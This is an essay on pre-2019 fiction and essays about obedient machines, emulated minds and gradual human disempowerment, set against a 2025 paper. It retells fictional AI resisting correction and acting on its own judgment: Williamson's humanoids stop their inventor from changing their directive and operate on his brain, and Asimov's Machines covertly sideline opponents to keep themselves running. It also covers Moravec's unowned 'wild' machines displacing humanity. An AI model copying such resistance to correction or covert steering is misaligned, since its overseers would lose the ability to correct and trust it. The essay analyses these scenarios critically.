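# Analyses before 2019 of competing AI owners and emulated minds under human control

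## Controllable machines, multipolar outcomes and the claim made in 2025

Before 2019, some writers considered what would happen to people if machines did not rebel. In the futures they described, the machines either obey their owners or are computer copies of human minds, and many owners, firms or states use them to compete with one another. Novelists took up the question first, starting with E. M. Forster in 1909. Economists, philosophers, roboticists and bloggers followed, and by 2018 the first researchers in AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle AI, had their own version of it. These writers all assumed that the machines would work, but they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether the result would be bad.

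Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the first full statement of the pessimistic answer in *Position*, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation on which all three have depended. They called this gradual disempowerment. Their claim is useful to compare with the older work, but both rely on a few concepts that need explaining first.

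### Machines that do what their owners want

A controllable machine reliably does what its owner or operator wants. A delivery robot is controllable if it takes a parcel to the address its owner typed in and stops when she tells it to, whether or not the parcel ought to go there.

The technical literature settled late on a name for this property, or one close to it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term intent alignment. Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. An assistant who buys apples, believing the employer likes them, is still aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Knowing more about the employer's tastes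 would make the assistant better but not more aligned. Intent alignment therefore concerns motive, while controllability also covers results. This difference matters little for most of the older texts, because their writers tend to assume machines that are both willing and competent.

Christiano's definition is deliberately narrow. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right. It also covers only one system and its operator. Suppose ten shipping companies each own a perfectly aligned scheduling system and tell it to take business from the other nine. All ten systems do what their operators want and so meet the definition, whether or not the owners and their crews like the resulting market.

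### One power or many

A multipolar outcome is a future in which no single agent, state or AI system holds decisive power. Today's world of rival states is multipolar, and it would stay so after very capable AI arrived as long as nobody used that AI to dominate everyone else.

The opposite of a multipolar outcome is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another, giving everyone a reason to join. A singleton may contain many people with quite different aims, as a liberal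 democracy does.

All singletons can solve coordination problems that span the whole world. Bostrom thought that some of these problems might have no solution while many independent powers stand at the top. Obvious examples were arms races and the risk that evolution among competing agents leads somewhere terrible, since there is no firm reason to think it always favours desirable outcomes. The drawback of a singleton is that everything depends on one power. A badly run state loses people and ground to its neighbours, but a singleton has no rivals to limit the damage if it governs badly.

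A multipolar outcome is also harder to forecast. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, the forecaster also needs to know how the agents interact. For a singleton, it is roughly enough to know what the one agent wants and can do, but a forecaster might know what every agent in a multipolar outcome wants and still get the result wrong, as in the case of the ten shipping companies.

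### Subsistence and selection

The older arguments rely mainly on two mechanisms, one of which concerns income. A subsistence wage is just enough pay to keep a worker running. In a Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, population grows until average income falls to that level. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described such a condition in the human past, when most people earned barely enough to survive and to raise, on average, two children to maturity.

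In a hypothetical valley, the fields feed 1,000 people at bare survival. A better plough doubles the harvest, and everyone eats twice as well until the population doubles, leaving 2,000 people at bare survival. Output has had a chance to grow faster than the human population because people take decades to produce another adult worker, whereas software can be copied in moments. *Superintelligence 17* gives Bostrom's view that this Malthusian result would arrive eventually even without machine minds, which would only bring it sooner.

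The other mechanism is selection, the process by which the types of agent, firm or state that gain resources fastest become the most common, whether or not anyone wants this. Bostrom (2009) gave the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has kept growing although many members leave. If half of each generation left, four or five children would still remain for every two parents. Without persuading any outsiders, the sect would multiply by 2.25 each generation and be more than three thousand times as large after ten. Bostrom concluded that if social and economic conditions somehow stayed as they are, Malthus would eventually turn out to be right.

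Selection does not require reproduction, either. If one haulage firm puts all its spare money into new lorries and another spends some of its profit on a pleasant canteen, the first will in time carry more freight than the second. The second firm's owners may go on preferring canteens, but canteens will become less common.

### Why copied minds belong here

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload", and *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book on a whole economy of such minds, calls it an "em". Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) described how one might be made. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model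 on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. In Hanson's example, an emulated contract lawyer would not need a childhood or law school, and neither would its copies.

Emulated minds bear on the same question as obedient machines. The usual fear about advanced AI is that its goals will be alien. In AXRP, Christiano gave the stock example of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, while humanity wants to flourish. An emulation starts with the desires of the person it copies, which are human and fairly familiar. If a world of emulations still goes wrong, alien goals did not start the trouble, so the cause must be competition, copying or the way the law divides wealth.

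*Superintelligence 27*, notes from the same reading group, records Bostrom's reservations about assuming that an emulation would be a faithful copy. A copy good enough to do paid work may not be faithful enough to keep its original's values, and nobody knows much about how an emulation would behave once engineers began to modify it. Human nature may also be a poor template, since humans are often not very nice. Most authors who use emulations still assume a faithful copy, and their arguments are easier to follow if the reader does too.

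Emulations also differ from controllable machines in being persons, and Hanson distinguished the two from the beginning. He compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner with hardly any reason to work. But he thought it especially unwise to treat emulations as property, because sharply segregated classes are the ones that rebel. An emulation that obeys therefore does so as an employee or a debtor would, and if pay falls to subsistence, a person has to live on it. The welfare of the humans outside the computer is the only concern with owned machines, but emulations have welfare of their own, so an outcome can be good for one population and wretched for the other.

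Saad (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, noted that deep learning dominates AI research, that progress towards fine-grained emulation of the human brain is modest by comparison, and that such emulations may not be feasible for decades. The emulation arguments are probably more useful now as thought experiments about competition than as predictions.

### The claim

Kulveit and colleagues presented *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people because people control them, explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because these systems could not run without them. Firms needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and a degree of cooperation. The lay summary makes the strong claim that these systems have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation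 to thrive. On this view, AI that does the work, makes the decisions and art, and provides companionship more competitively than people removes that need. The paper's clearest example is a state that lives on taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour, and so has little incentive to keep those citizens represented.

Trouble in one system then spreads to the next. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Those who resist the pressure to replace people eventually lose their place to those who do not. All of this can happen without any machine disobeying or any group of machines plotting. *Position* therefore concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. It argues that the loss would be global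 and permanent and, because human flourishing takes substantial resources, could plausibly end in extinction. It adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In their section on related work, Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge earlier writing on these ideas, including two works by Bostrom. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists the slow erosion of human values by evolution as one way to lose the future, and *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar outcomes. They also cite a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on how economic and military competition steers technology, a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about companies that run and trade with one another without any people, Hanson's *The Age of Em*, and work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI affects the distribution of income. The oldest of these dates from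 2002, eight years after Hanson's first essay on copied minds and almost a century after Forster's story.

### Six questions for the earlier texts

"Anticipated" can mean foreseeing all of the 2025 claim or only part of it. An author who in 1950 foresaw mass unemployment anticipated one part, but may have missed the rest or considered and rejected it. The claim can be divided into six questions, and an author can answer yes to some and no to others.

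1. Do the machines obey? If the trouble in a story starts when the robots revolt, the story belongs to another tradition. For emulations the matching question is whether they keep human motives and respect the law.
2. Does human labour lose its value? This can mean that nobody will pay for human work at all, or that the pay sinks below what a human body needs. Emulations complicate the matter, since they may be fully employed and very poor.
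3. Does owning machines protect people? If wages vanish while profits soar, anyone with enough shares is rich. Some of the earlier authors rest their optimism on exactly this, so it matters whether they also explain who enforces the shareholder's title, and why the enforcer would go on bothering.
4. Do institutions stop needing people? A government can lose its reason to listen to its citizens while every one of them is still comfortably fed.
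5. Does competition punish those who hold back? It is one thing for owners to replace people because they like the savings, and another for them to do it because a rival will ruin them otherwise. Only in the second case is a change of heart by one owner useless.
6. Is the loss permanent? Unemployment in a slump passes. The 2025 claim concerns a loss that people cannot vote, strike or buy their way out of afterwards.

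The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. An economist may show that wages collapse and then, by assuming secure property rights, arrive at a world of leisured shareholders. The answer is then yes on both labour and ownership, and secure ownership removes most of the harm from the collapse in wages. Agreement about competition does not settle the question of institutions either, because rival states might compete for contented citizens if they still brought those states some advantage.

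The question about institutions matters most to the 2025 argument, which depends on the claim that societies have served their members only because they needed their labour. If law, habit or affection also played a part, the end of human labour would weaken people's position without necessarily destroying it. Permanence is the hardest to define. A Malthusian condition lasts because every gain supports more people, and it could end if somebody gained the power to limit numbers. Citizens whom the state no longer needs are in a different position, because they have lost the means they would use to reverse the loss.

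## Stories of obedient machines that leave people idle or powerless, 1909–2003

Five stories begin with machines that work. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" appeared in 1909. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) followed after the Second World War. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, put *Manna* online in 2003, three years after the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about robotics. People lose something in each story even though the machines do not revolt, but what they lose differs considerably.

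### A machine that nobody understands

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground rooms, with buttons for everything they want, including food, clothing, literature and hot baths. Vashti, the main character, lectures on music to an audience she never meets. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, asks her to visit him in person, which she finds strange because she can see him on a screen.

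For most of the story the Machine works as its builders intended, but it does not adjust to individual wishes. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and changing hers would mean altering the Machine. A Central Committee makes the rules and can expel people to the surface, where the air kills them. It abolishes the respirators that people need for visiting the surface, and later announces the return of religion, with the Machine as the god. Forster denies that the Committee is really in charge. He writes that it yields both times to a pressure whose origin nobody knows, and that it no more causes these changes than the kings of the imperial age caused that age's wars.

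In "The Machine Stops", people gradually lose the competence to maintain the Machine. Each year, workers know their own duties better but their neighbours' duties less well. The designers who understood the whole Machine have died, and none of their successors has mastered more than part of the directions they left. When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, although the Central Committee does not accept personal complaints. People get used to the noise, and then to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. One day the beds fail to arrive, and the Mending Apparatus itself is found to need repair. Eventually the whole Machine stops and the inhabitants die in the dark.

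Kuno explains that people made the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." This is close to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that societies have served people because they needed them. But Forster's Machine still needs people, and it fails because those who tend it have become too ignorant to keep it going. The loss is not total, since Kuno has met people living on the surface and expects them to carry on.

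In *When the Machine Stops*, the critic Paul March-Russel reads the story as one of alienation by technology, in which people become less able to imagine a different reality and share it with one another. The text supports this. Before respirators are abolished, anyone with a permit may visit the surface, but hardly anyone wants to. Vashti's door opens on a plain hinge unconnected to the power station, but she looks out at the tunnel and shuts the door again.

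### Machines that obey a rule

In *With Folded Hands*, Williamson (1947) described the humanoids, small black robots that do not break down and are all limbs of one central brain on a distant planet. Their inventor, Sledge, had made a discovery in physics that led to a war and ruined his world. He gave the humanoids a Prime Directive to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. Because politicians and adventurers had wanted robots without such limits for looting other planets, Sledge built the central brain so that no one could ever change the Directive.

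The humanoids arrive in an ordinary town offering a free trial. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, loses a salesman whose new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans after noticing the newcomers' very large deposit, and humanoids are soon standing at its teller windows. Underhill's wife accepts the free trial and is delighted with the cooking. The humanoids don't have to use force, at least at first, because nearly everyone willingly signs over their property in exchange for the service.

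*Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), which first printed the story, blamed the second half of the Directive in its blurb, saying that to serve and obey was good but to protect was to destroy. The trouble comes from how much the humanoids count as harm, because if any risk of injury counts, guarding people leaves very little room for obeying them. The humanoids plan to take over all driving because driving is dangerous. They forbid science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. Underhill cannot let himself into his own bathroom because the new doors have no knobs. On worlds where people stayed unhappy, the humanoids used drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery, after which the patients reported that they were very happy.

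Sledge eventually realizes what he has done and tries to rewrite the Directive so that people may risk their lives if they choose. The humanoids stop him, reasoning that a man who wants to alter the Directive has become a danger. He had built in an exemption that forbids them to touch him or enter his rooms uninvited, but they ignore it when he reaches for the crucial relays. His last weapon also fails, and they operate on his brain.

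The humanoids are obedient but not controllable, because they keep doing what Sledge wanted decades ago against his present wishes. They would also fail Christiano's test for alignment, and it is hard to say who their operator is. Williamson's story is therefore about the danger of giving a powerful machine an order that nobody can take back, and it does not show that controllable machines can make life miserable. In its account of the takeover, which is more relevant to the later argument, households, firms and courts each hand over their work because the replacement does it better.

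Asimov's robots follow almost the same rules, with gentler results. The Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They also require it to obey orders and to protect itself, as long as the earlier laws allow. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, treats Williamson's Directive as a shorter statement of the same principles. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, Stoddard reads Williamson as looking at Asimov's benevolent robots from another angle, rather than returning to the monstrous robots of earlier fiction.

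In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) put enormous computers called the Machines in charge of the world economy. War and unemployment have ended, but Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about some small errors: a surplus of steel, a canal behind schedule, a few people out of a job. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are in perfect order, though to Byerley they seem to be starting to glitch, which is how Deseret News (2026) introduced the plot. Some of the managers involved belong to a society that opposes the Machines, and they have been ignoring the Machines' directions. The Machines expected this and allowed for it. They let just enough go wrong to remove these people from positions of influence, because they regard their own survival as necessary to humanity's welfare.

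No official ordered this. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and the duty not to harm humanity outranks any instruction. People have lost political control but almost nothing else, since they keep their incomes and most keep their jobs. They do not know that anything has changed. Calvin does not know what future the Machines are steering towards, and she thinks they may never tell, because knowing it might hurt people.

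Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say in its future, because economic forces, the weather and the fortunes of war had always decided it, and nobody understood those either. That is a good objection to any argument about disempowerment, because people can only lose control that they had. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people had some influence over the old forces without understanding them. A king who lost a war still needed soldiers for the next one, and they could desert. The Machines, by contrast, have already allowed for the disobedience of the story's anti-Machine society.

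### Machines that obey their owners

In the other two stories the machines do what living people tell them. *Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952) is set in Ilium, an American factory city, ten years after a war. While the workers were away fighting, the engineers and managers learned to run the factories almost without them, and there were riots when the workers came back. The engineers had also recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on a loop of tape, which they can now use to run one lathe or a thousand. The tape is like a crude version of Hanson's copied lawyer, since it multiplies Hertz's skill and leaves Hertz without a job.

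The managers and engineers of a single national industrial organisation give the orders, and a giant computer called EPICAC works out how much of everything the country should make. The country still has an elected president, who mostly makes speeches. Anyone who cannot do a job better than a machine goes into the army or a public-works corps nicknamed the Reeks and Wrecks. These people have houses and appliances, and a reader's note on the blog kirk.is (2023) describes them as cash poor but gadget rich. One housewife is quite pleased that her washing machine has broken, because doing the laundry by hand gives her something to do.

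A rebellion led in part by Paul Proteus, the manager of the Ilium Works, fails. Even before it ends, some of the people who smashed the machines are happily repairing one that sells soft drinks. They enjoy being useful, and the most readily available work is rebuilding the machines that left them with nothing useful to do. Vonnegut gives no reason to think that a successful rebellion would have ended differently.

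Brain's story *Manna* begins in a fast-food chain called Burger-G, which installs a program, also called Manna, to manage its staff. Workers wear headsets, and the program tells them what to do one small step at a time. Brain remarks that nobody thought of it as a robot, since it was only software on a PC. It replaces the managers first and makes the workers more productive. Later, the Manna systems of different companies begin to exchange information about their staff, so a worker who loses one job may be unable to find another. Then robots that can see well enough to do the work replace the workers too.

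In Brain's story, the government houses the unemployed in dormitories made of terrafoam, a very cheap building material of foamed and baked clay. Robots put up a whole building in a week. They could have built houses instead, since the country has no shortages, but there is little willingness to share. Officials have decided that choices are wasted on people who live on welfare, so the residents get a bed and a cafeteria instead of money.

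Jacob, the narrator, gets out because his father bought shares in a company that has set up a new society in Australia. Every citizen there is a shareholder. They own the robots and the resources jointly, and each receives the same allowance of credits to spend. Nobody needs a job, so people spend their time on whatever interests them and share the results. Brain's two societies have much the same technology but differ in who owns it. In America the output belongs to the owners, and everybody else gets what the government will pay for.

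The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because Brain's Australians also accept an implant and constant monitoring, and referees can take control of someone's body to prevent a crime. Brain presents this as a safety feature, but whoever directs the referees could do almost anything, and equal shares would not stop them. Jacob also leaves the dormitory only because he owns a share, which somebody bought for him when he was too young to know. Most of the people he leaves behind have none.

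### One system and few rivals

In most of these stories nobody has a competitor, so selection, which needs several rival firms or states, cannot operate. Forster has one Machine for the whole earth, Asimov has one world government, and Vonnegut's America has one industrial organisation. The humanoids are millions of bodies sharing one brain, and once they have taken over a planet, no other kind of machine is left to buy. Bostrom's term "singleton" fits Asimov's world well and nearly fits Forster's. The people in "The Machine Stops" decline because they depend on something they no longer understand. They could have kept up their repair skills or let more of the young walk on the surface, and no rival would have ruined them for it.

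In *Player Piano* the harm comes largely from the managers' values. They have the power to pursue efficiency, and they give little thought to workers like Rudy Hertz. Different managers could have kept some human jobs with a modest loss of output. The system began during a war, which a country that refused to automate might have lost. But that competition is over by the time the story takes place, and the factories are still cutting jobs.

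Underhill is a better example of competition punishing someone for holding back. He refuses to sign over his business, which brings him an eviction order, and he loses the business anyway because customers prefer the humanoids. But the competition lasts only a few weeks, since the winner is a monopoly from the start.

Competition plays a larger part in *Manna* than in the other stories. Brain writes that by about 2014 nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers was installing the software, and that they had to do so to compete. An owner who kept human managers would presumably have lost sales. This part of the story follows the logic of selection, but no rival forces the American government to house people in baked-clay dormitories, and Brain does not claim that one does. On the book's contents page, he describes two contrasting outcomes and asks which one society will choose.

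The later writers on competition would say that this question skips the difficulty, since society might not be able to choose. If generous countries fell behind stingy ones, Australia would have to cut its allowance or risk losing to a country that had never paid one. Brain avoids this problem by giving Australia a technological lead. The fan-written site TV Tropes notes that other countries would need at least 20 years to match its technology, which includes a space elevator. Australia can therefore share its wealth without falling behind. That may be right, but it is an assumption on which the happy half of the book depends.

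### What a story can establish

A story can refute the claim that an outcome is impossible by describing that outcome without contradiction. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", machines protect people and everyone has enough to eat, but people are no longer in charge. *Manna* likewise shows that cheaper production need not make everybody richer.

Stories can also test what people care about. Surgery makes the humanoids' patients happy, but most readers find it appalling, which suggests they value something besides feeling happy, such as running their own lives. The test is not entirely fair, because the narrator's descriptions also affect how readers react. Forster introduces Vashti as a lump of flesh with a face as white as a fungus, so few readers will want to change places with her, even though she is fairly content until the beds stop coming. A more sympathetic narrator could have described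 her as a scholar with thousands of friends and no housework.

A story can't show how likely its future is. The author decides what the machines can do and how everyone responds, and each added detail makes the future easier to picture but less likely to happen in full. The plot depends on Sledge locking the central brain permanently. If he had left himself a way in, he would have revised the Directive and the plot would have ended.

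Brain gave *Manna* dates, which allow a small check on its predictions. A forum thread from August 2003, *robotic doom?* (2003), quotes the opening as it then stood, with the takeover starting at Burger-G on May 17, 2010. The text now on Brain's site says May 17 but omits the year. Most American low-wage employers had not put their staff under the command of headsets by 2014, but software now directs a great many warehouse and delivery workers, so the idea has proved more accurate than the timetable. Brain meant *Manna* as more than a story. In *Tell Your Friends about Robotic Freedom*, Brain (2020) called robots inevitable and expected them to displace tens of millions of people. Judging that forecast requires other methods, such as economists' models of wages, where a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes.

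### Living without necessary work

Williamson and Vonnegut care most about the harm of purposelessness, which is having nothing to do that needs doing. Unemployed people often suffer from poverty and powerlessness as well, so the three are easy to confuse, but the stories help to distinguish them. Asimov's citizens have lost their power but still have jobs. The housewife with the broken washing machine is not hungry, and a larger allowance would buy her more appliances and leave her even less to do. A vote that counted would not give her much to do either. Sledge, after touring a planet that the humanoids had made safe and rich, called the futility there worse than war or want.

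Sledge may have been wrong about this. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and Bostrom asks whether life could still be worth living, concluding broadly that it could.

The argument distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, the writer Calum Chace explains, there are no jobs left for humans, but they can still cook, bring up children or train for a marathon, and their efforts make a difference. In deep redundancy, those efforts are pointless too. Exercise, for instance, would be unnecessary if tiny machines in the bloodstream kept everyone fit. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, asks what there would be to live for in a world where AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including improving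 that person.

Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the more superficial problem. People could develop a culture of leisure and educate children to enjoy free time rather than for employment, and some groups in history have lived more or less this way. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, calls most earlier utopias shallow because they still have scarcity and sickness and merely handle them better. Brain's Australia is mostly a shallow utopia in this sense. Nobody there has to work, but people can still do something for their neighbours, such as designing a good jacket.

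Bostrom has several partial answers to the deeper problem. People can enjoy pleasure and absorbing experiences, such as looking at something beautiful, without being useful. Some activities are worth doing for their own sake. People can also adopt goals that rule out help. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but having a machine carry it there would spoil the game. Some purposes also survive because they involve other people. Kuno, in Forster's 1909 story, is a good example, because he wants his mother to make the journey to see him, and no improvement to the screen could replace that.

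Chess gives some support to this view. One of Sledge's complaints was that the humanoids played it better than any human. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still play and seem to enjoy it about as much as before. It is less clear that the same holds for science or medicine, where the aim is to find something out or to cure someone. A researcher who learns that the answer has been available for years may not be consoled by having found it independently. Chace doubts that the situation would ever arise, because solving one problem has always turned up several others.

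Bostrom's reply weakens Williamson's story, because much of the misery in it comes from prohibition. Golfers and mountaineers could presumably live well alongside superior machines, but the humanoids would take away the mountaineers' ice axes. The reply weakens the other stories much less, because *Deep Utopia* assumes that people have already governed the technology well. Asimov's citizens are not idle, so advice about leisure doesn't help them. The residents of Brain's dormitories have plenty of free time, but they would need money, or a government with some reason to listen to them, before they could do much with it.

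## Moravec's automated companies and Joy's warning, 1988–2000

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that machines would replace people and gave dates. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people inherit both genes and culture, which includes everything from language to engineering. Culture has so far needed human brains and bodies. Moravec predicted that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without people, and human DNA will be "out of a job".

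*After Life* (1989), an article Moravec adapted from the book, gives the arithmetic behind its dates for computers to match the human brain. The retina's million output fibres each carry about ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Because the price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he estimated that a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

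In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec extended the forecast to business. After 2050, machines could run companies and do research as well as physical work. Production would move into space and pay for a nature preserve on Earth, where people would live. His second book on the subject, *Robot* (1999), discusses how people could live in a fully automated economy. He had worked through much of its scenario in an essay six years earlier.

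### Retirement from birth

In that essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec began by noting that hairdressers and entertainers could earn a living because farm and factory workers spent their wages on haircuts and shows. Robots would buy neither, so if they took over the farms and factories, money would flow into those industries and stop coming back. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

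Shareholders would still receive dividends and could pay everyone else to serve them. Moravec compared this to feudalism, with robots as the serfs and company owners as the lords. He thought voters would not put up with it for long and would tax the robot companies to pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he called redistribution the only answer, despite his "free-market reflexes".

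By the time he wrote *Robot*, Moravec did not expect shares to protect anyone permanently. According to a review in The Globe and Mail, he predicted that capitalism would end within a century because companies that pay their owners would lose to companies that don't. A mining company that pays a third of its profit to shareholders has less to spend on new machines than a rival that pays them nothing. But the pensions are vulnerable for the same reason, because the taxes that fund them also take money out of a company and put it at a disadvantage unless every competitor pays them too.

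Moravec saw part of this difficulty. In the 1993 essay, he expected companies to leave communities that taxed them too heavily, and he told Blair that international regulation might be needed to protect countries that could not protect themselves. He did not explain who would stop a country from offering lower taxes to attract robots from other countries.

Moravec's main examples of contented, idle populations were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers hired with oil money did the kind of work he expected robots to do. Citizens had free health care and undemanding government jobs. These countries are reasonable evidence that a state may go on feeding people whose work it doesn't need. But they are monarchies, so they are poor evidence that voters will stay in charge, which Moravec's pensions depend on. They fit Kulveit and colleagues' example of a state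 living on AI profits just as well, since their citizens are comfortable but have a limited say in government.

### Companies with the law built in

Moravec would not let robots vote, and he thought this would be one of the few advantages people kept. As a safeguard, each company's software would contain an elaborate version of Asimov's Three Laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law, with weights for settling conflicts between rules. Such a company would not want to cheat and would willingly die to stay within the law. "Police" clauses would make lawful companies act together against a rogue, and anti-trust clauses would make a company that grew too large split into competitors.

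Charles Platt, who interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995, objected in *Superhumanism* that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws, and he expected this to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

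In the 1993 essay, Moravec also predicted that companies competing for customers would develop detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers." He did not seem very worried about this, but it is a problem even if the companies break no laws, because their customers are also the voters who set their taxes and write their laws. A company that can sell people almost anything could presumably persuade them to cut its taxes, unless the built-in laws forbade it, and the same voters would have to keep those laws in place.

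In Moravec's own account, the arrangement breaks down when a parent company goes bankrupt. Companies put research divisions on asteroids because of high taxes and the need for large experiments, and the divisions can build whatever they need there from local materials. A division obeys its parent company while the parent exists. If the parent fails, the division has no customers or tax office, but it can still repair and redesign itself. Its built-in laws concern dealings with humans, so they seldom apply, and they matter less as the division alters itself without human voters to direct the changes.

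Moravec called these orphaned divisions "Exes", a name he also gave to people who renounced their legal standing as humans, became robots and left Earth. The Exes would trade and cooperate a good deal, but an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten for its materials and energy. Exes could plan ahead better than animals, but not well enough to escape selection, so the designs that happened to work would become more common. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec summarised *Robot* by distinguishing "tame" intelligences, which would support people for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints, to which the future belongs. He told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth too, and that humanity would not last long after that.

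The ending of this forecast is partly about losing control of machines, since people can control only the tame machines and not the wild ones. Unusually, control lapses when a business closes and nobody takes over its property. But *Robot* also contains an argument for the same ending that doesn't involve wild machines.

### Outbid by the robots

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy quoted at length a passage in which Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America. By Moravec's account, after a land bridge rose at Panama and joined the continents, placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter,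 energy and space, driving the prices of all three beyond human reach.

The argument holds even though robots make most goods very cheap, because they cannot make more land or sunlight. Suppose a family can pay $1,000 a year to rent a field that feeds them, and a robot company can earn $5,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels. The company can outbid the family without breaking a law or intending any harm. A family that owned the field would be much better off, since they could charge the company rent, so the argument applies most directly to people who own nothing.

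The comparison between people and marsupials is loose because marsupials had no government that could tax the newcomers, and Moravec relied on that difference. He wrote that taxes would give people "breathing room", and that robot labour might support them in high style, perhaps for a long while. The fate of the marsupials therefore indicates what to expect if the taxes stop, but it is not evidence that they will stop.

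### Why Moravec was not alarmed

Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children. In the preview of *Robot* he called them "ourselves in more potent form", and thought people should give them every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute. As a practical reason, he told Platt that sooner or later a meteor, a disease or a change in the climate would cause a disaster that biological humans could not deal with but their robot descendants might survive. He also thought people had already played out most of the interesting human stories, and asked whether anyone wanted "the same old human soap opera" for thousands of years more. Platt reported that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

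Moravec's comparison of robots with children has a weakness. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and children do not usually cause their parents' deaths by outbidding them for food. Moravec's robots would displace people who might otherwise have gone on living and had ordinary children.

It is also unclear how much the later generations would resemble their parents. Moravec expected the Exes to remain decent because a good reputation is valuable to immortals with excellent memories, but this reason holds only while decency benefits them. He gave no similar reason to expect them to keep a sense of humour or a liking for music, and he thought selection would gradually change even their most basic principles.

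The idea still has supporters. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host telling a table of AI workers that theirs is the last generation that will need to think about having children biologically.

### The passage in Kurzweil's book

In 1998 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book quoted a passage about the future of intelligent machines from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and named him only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and two newspapers had printed the manifesto in 1995 under the threat of more bombs. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some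 merit in the reasoning, and he began showing the passage to friends without telling them who had written it.

Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. He argues that the outcome is bad whether people then let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

People would come to depend on machines by letting them make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions gave better results. People would not deliberately hand over power, and the machines would not seize it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for any human to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This could happen even if every machine had done as its owner asked up to that point.

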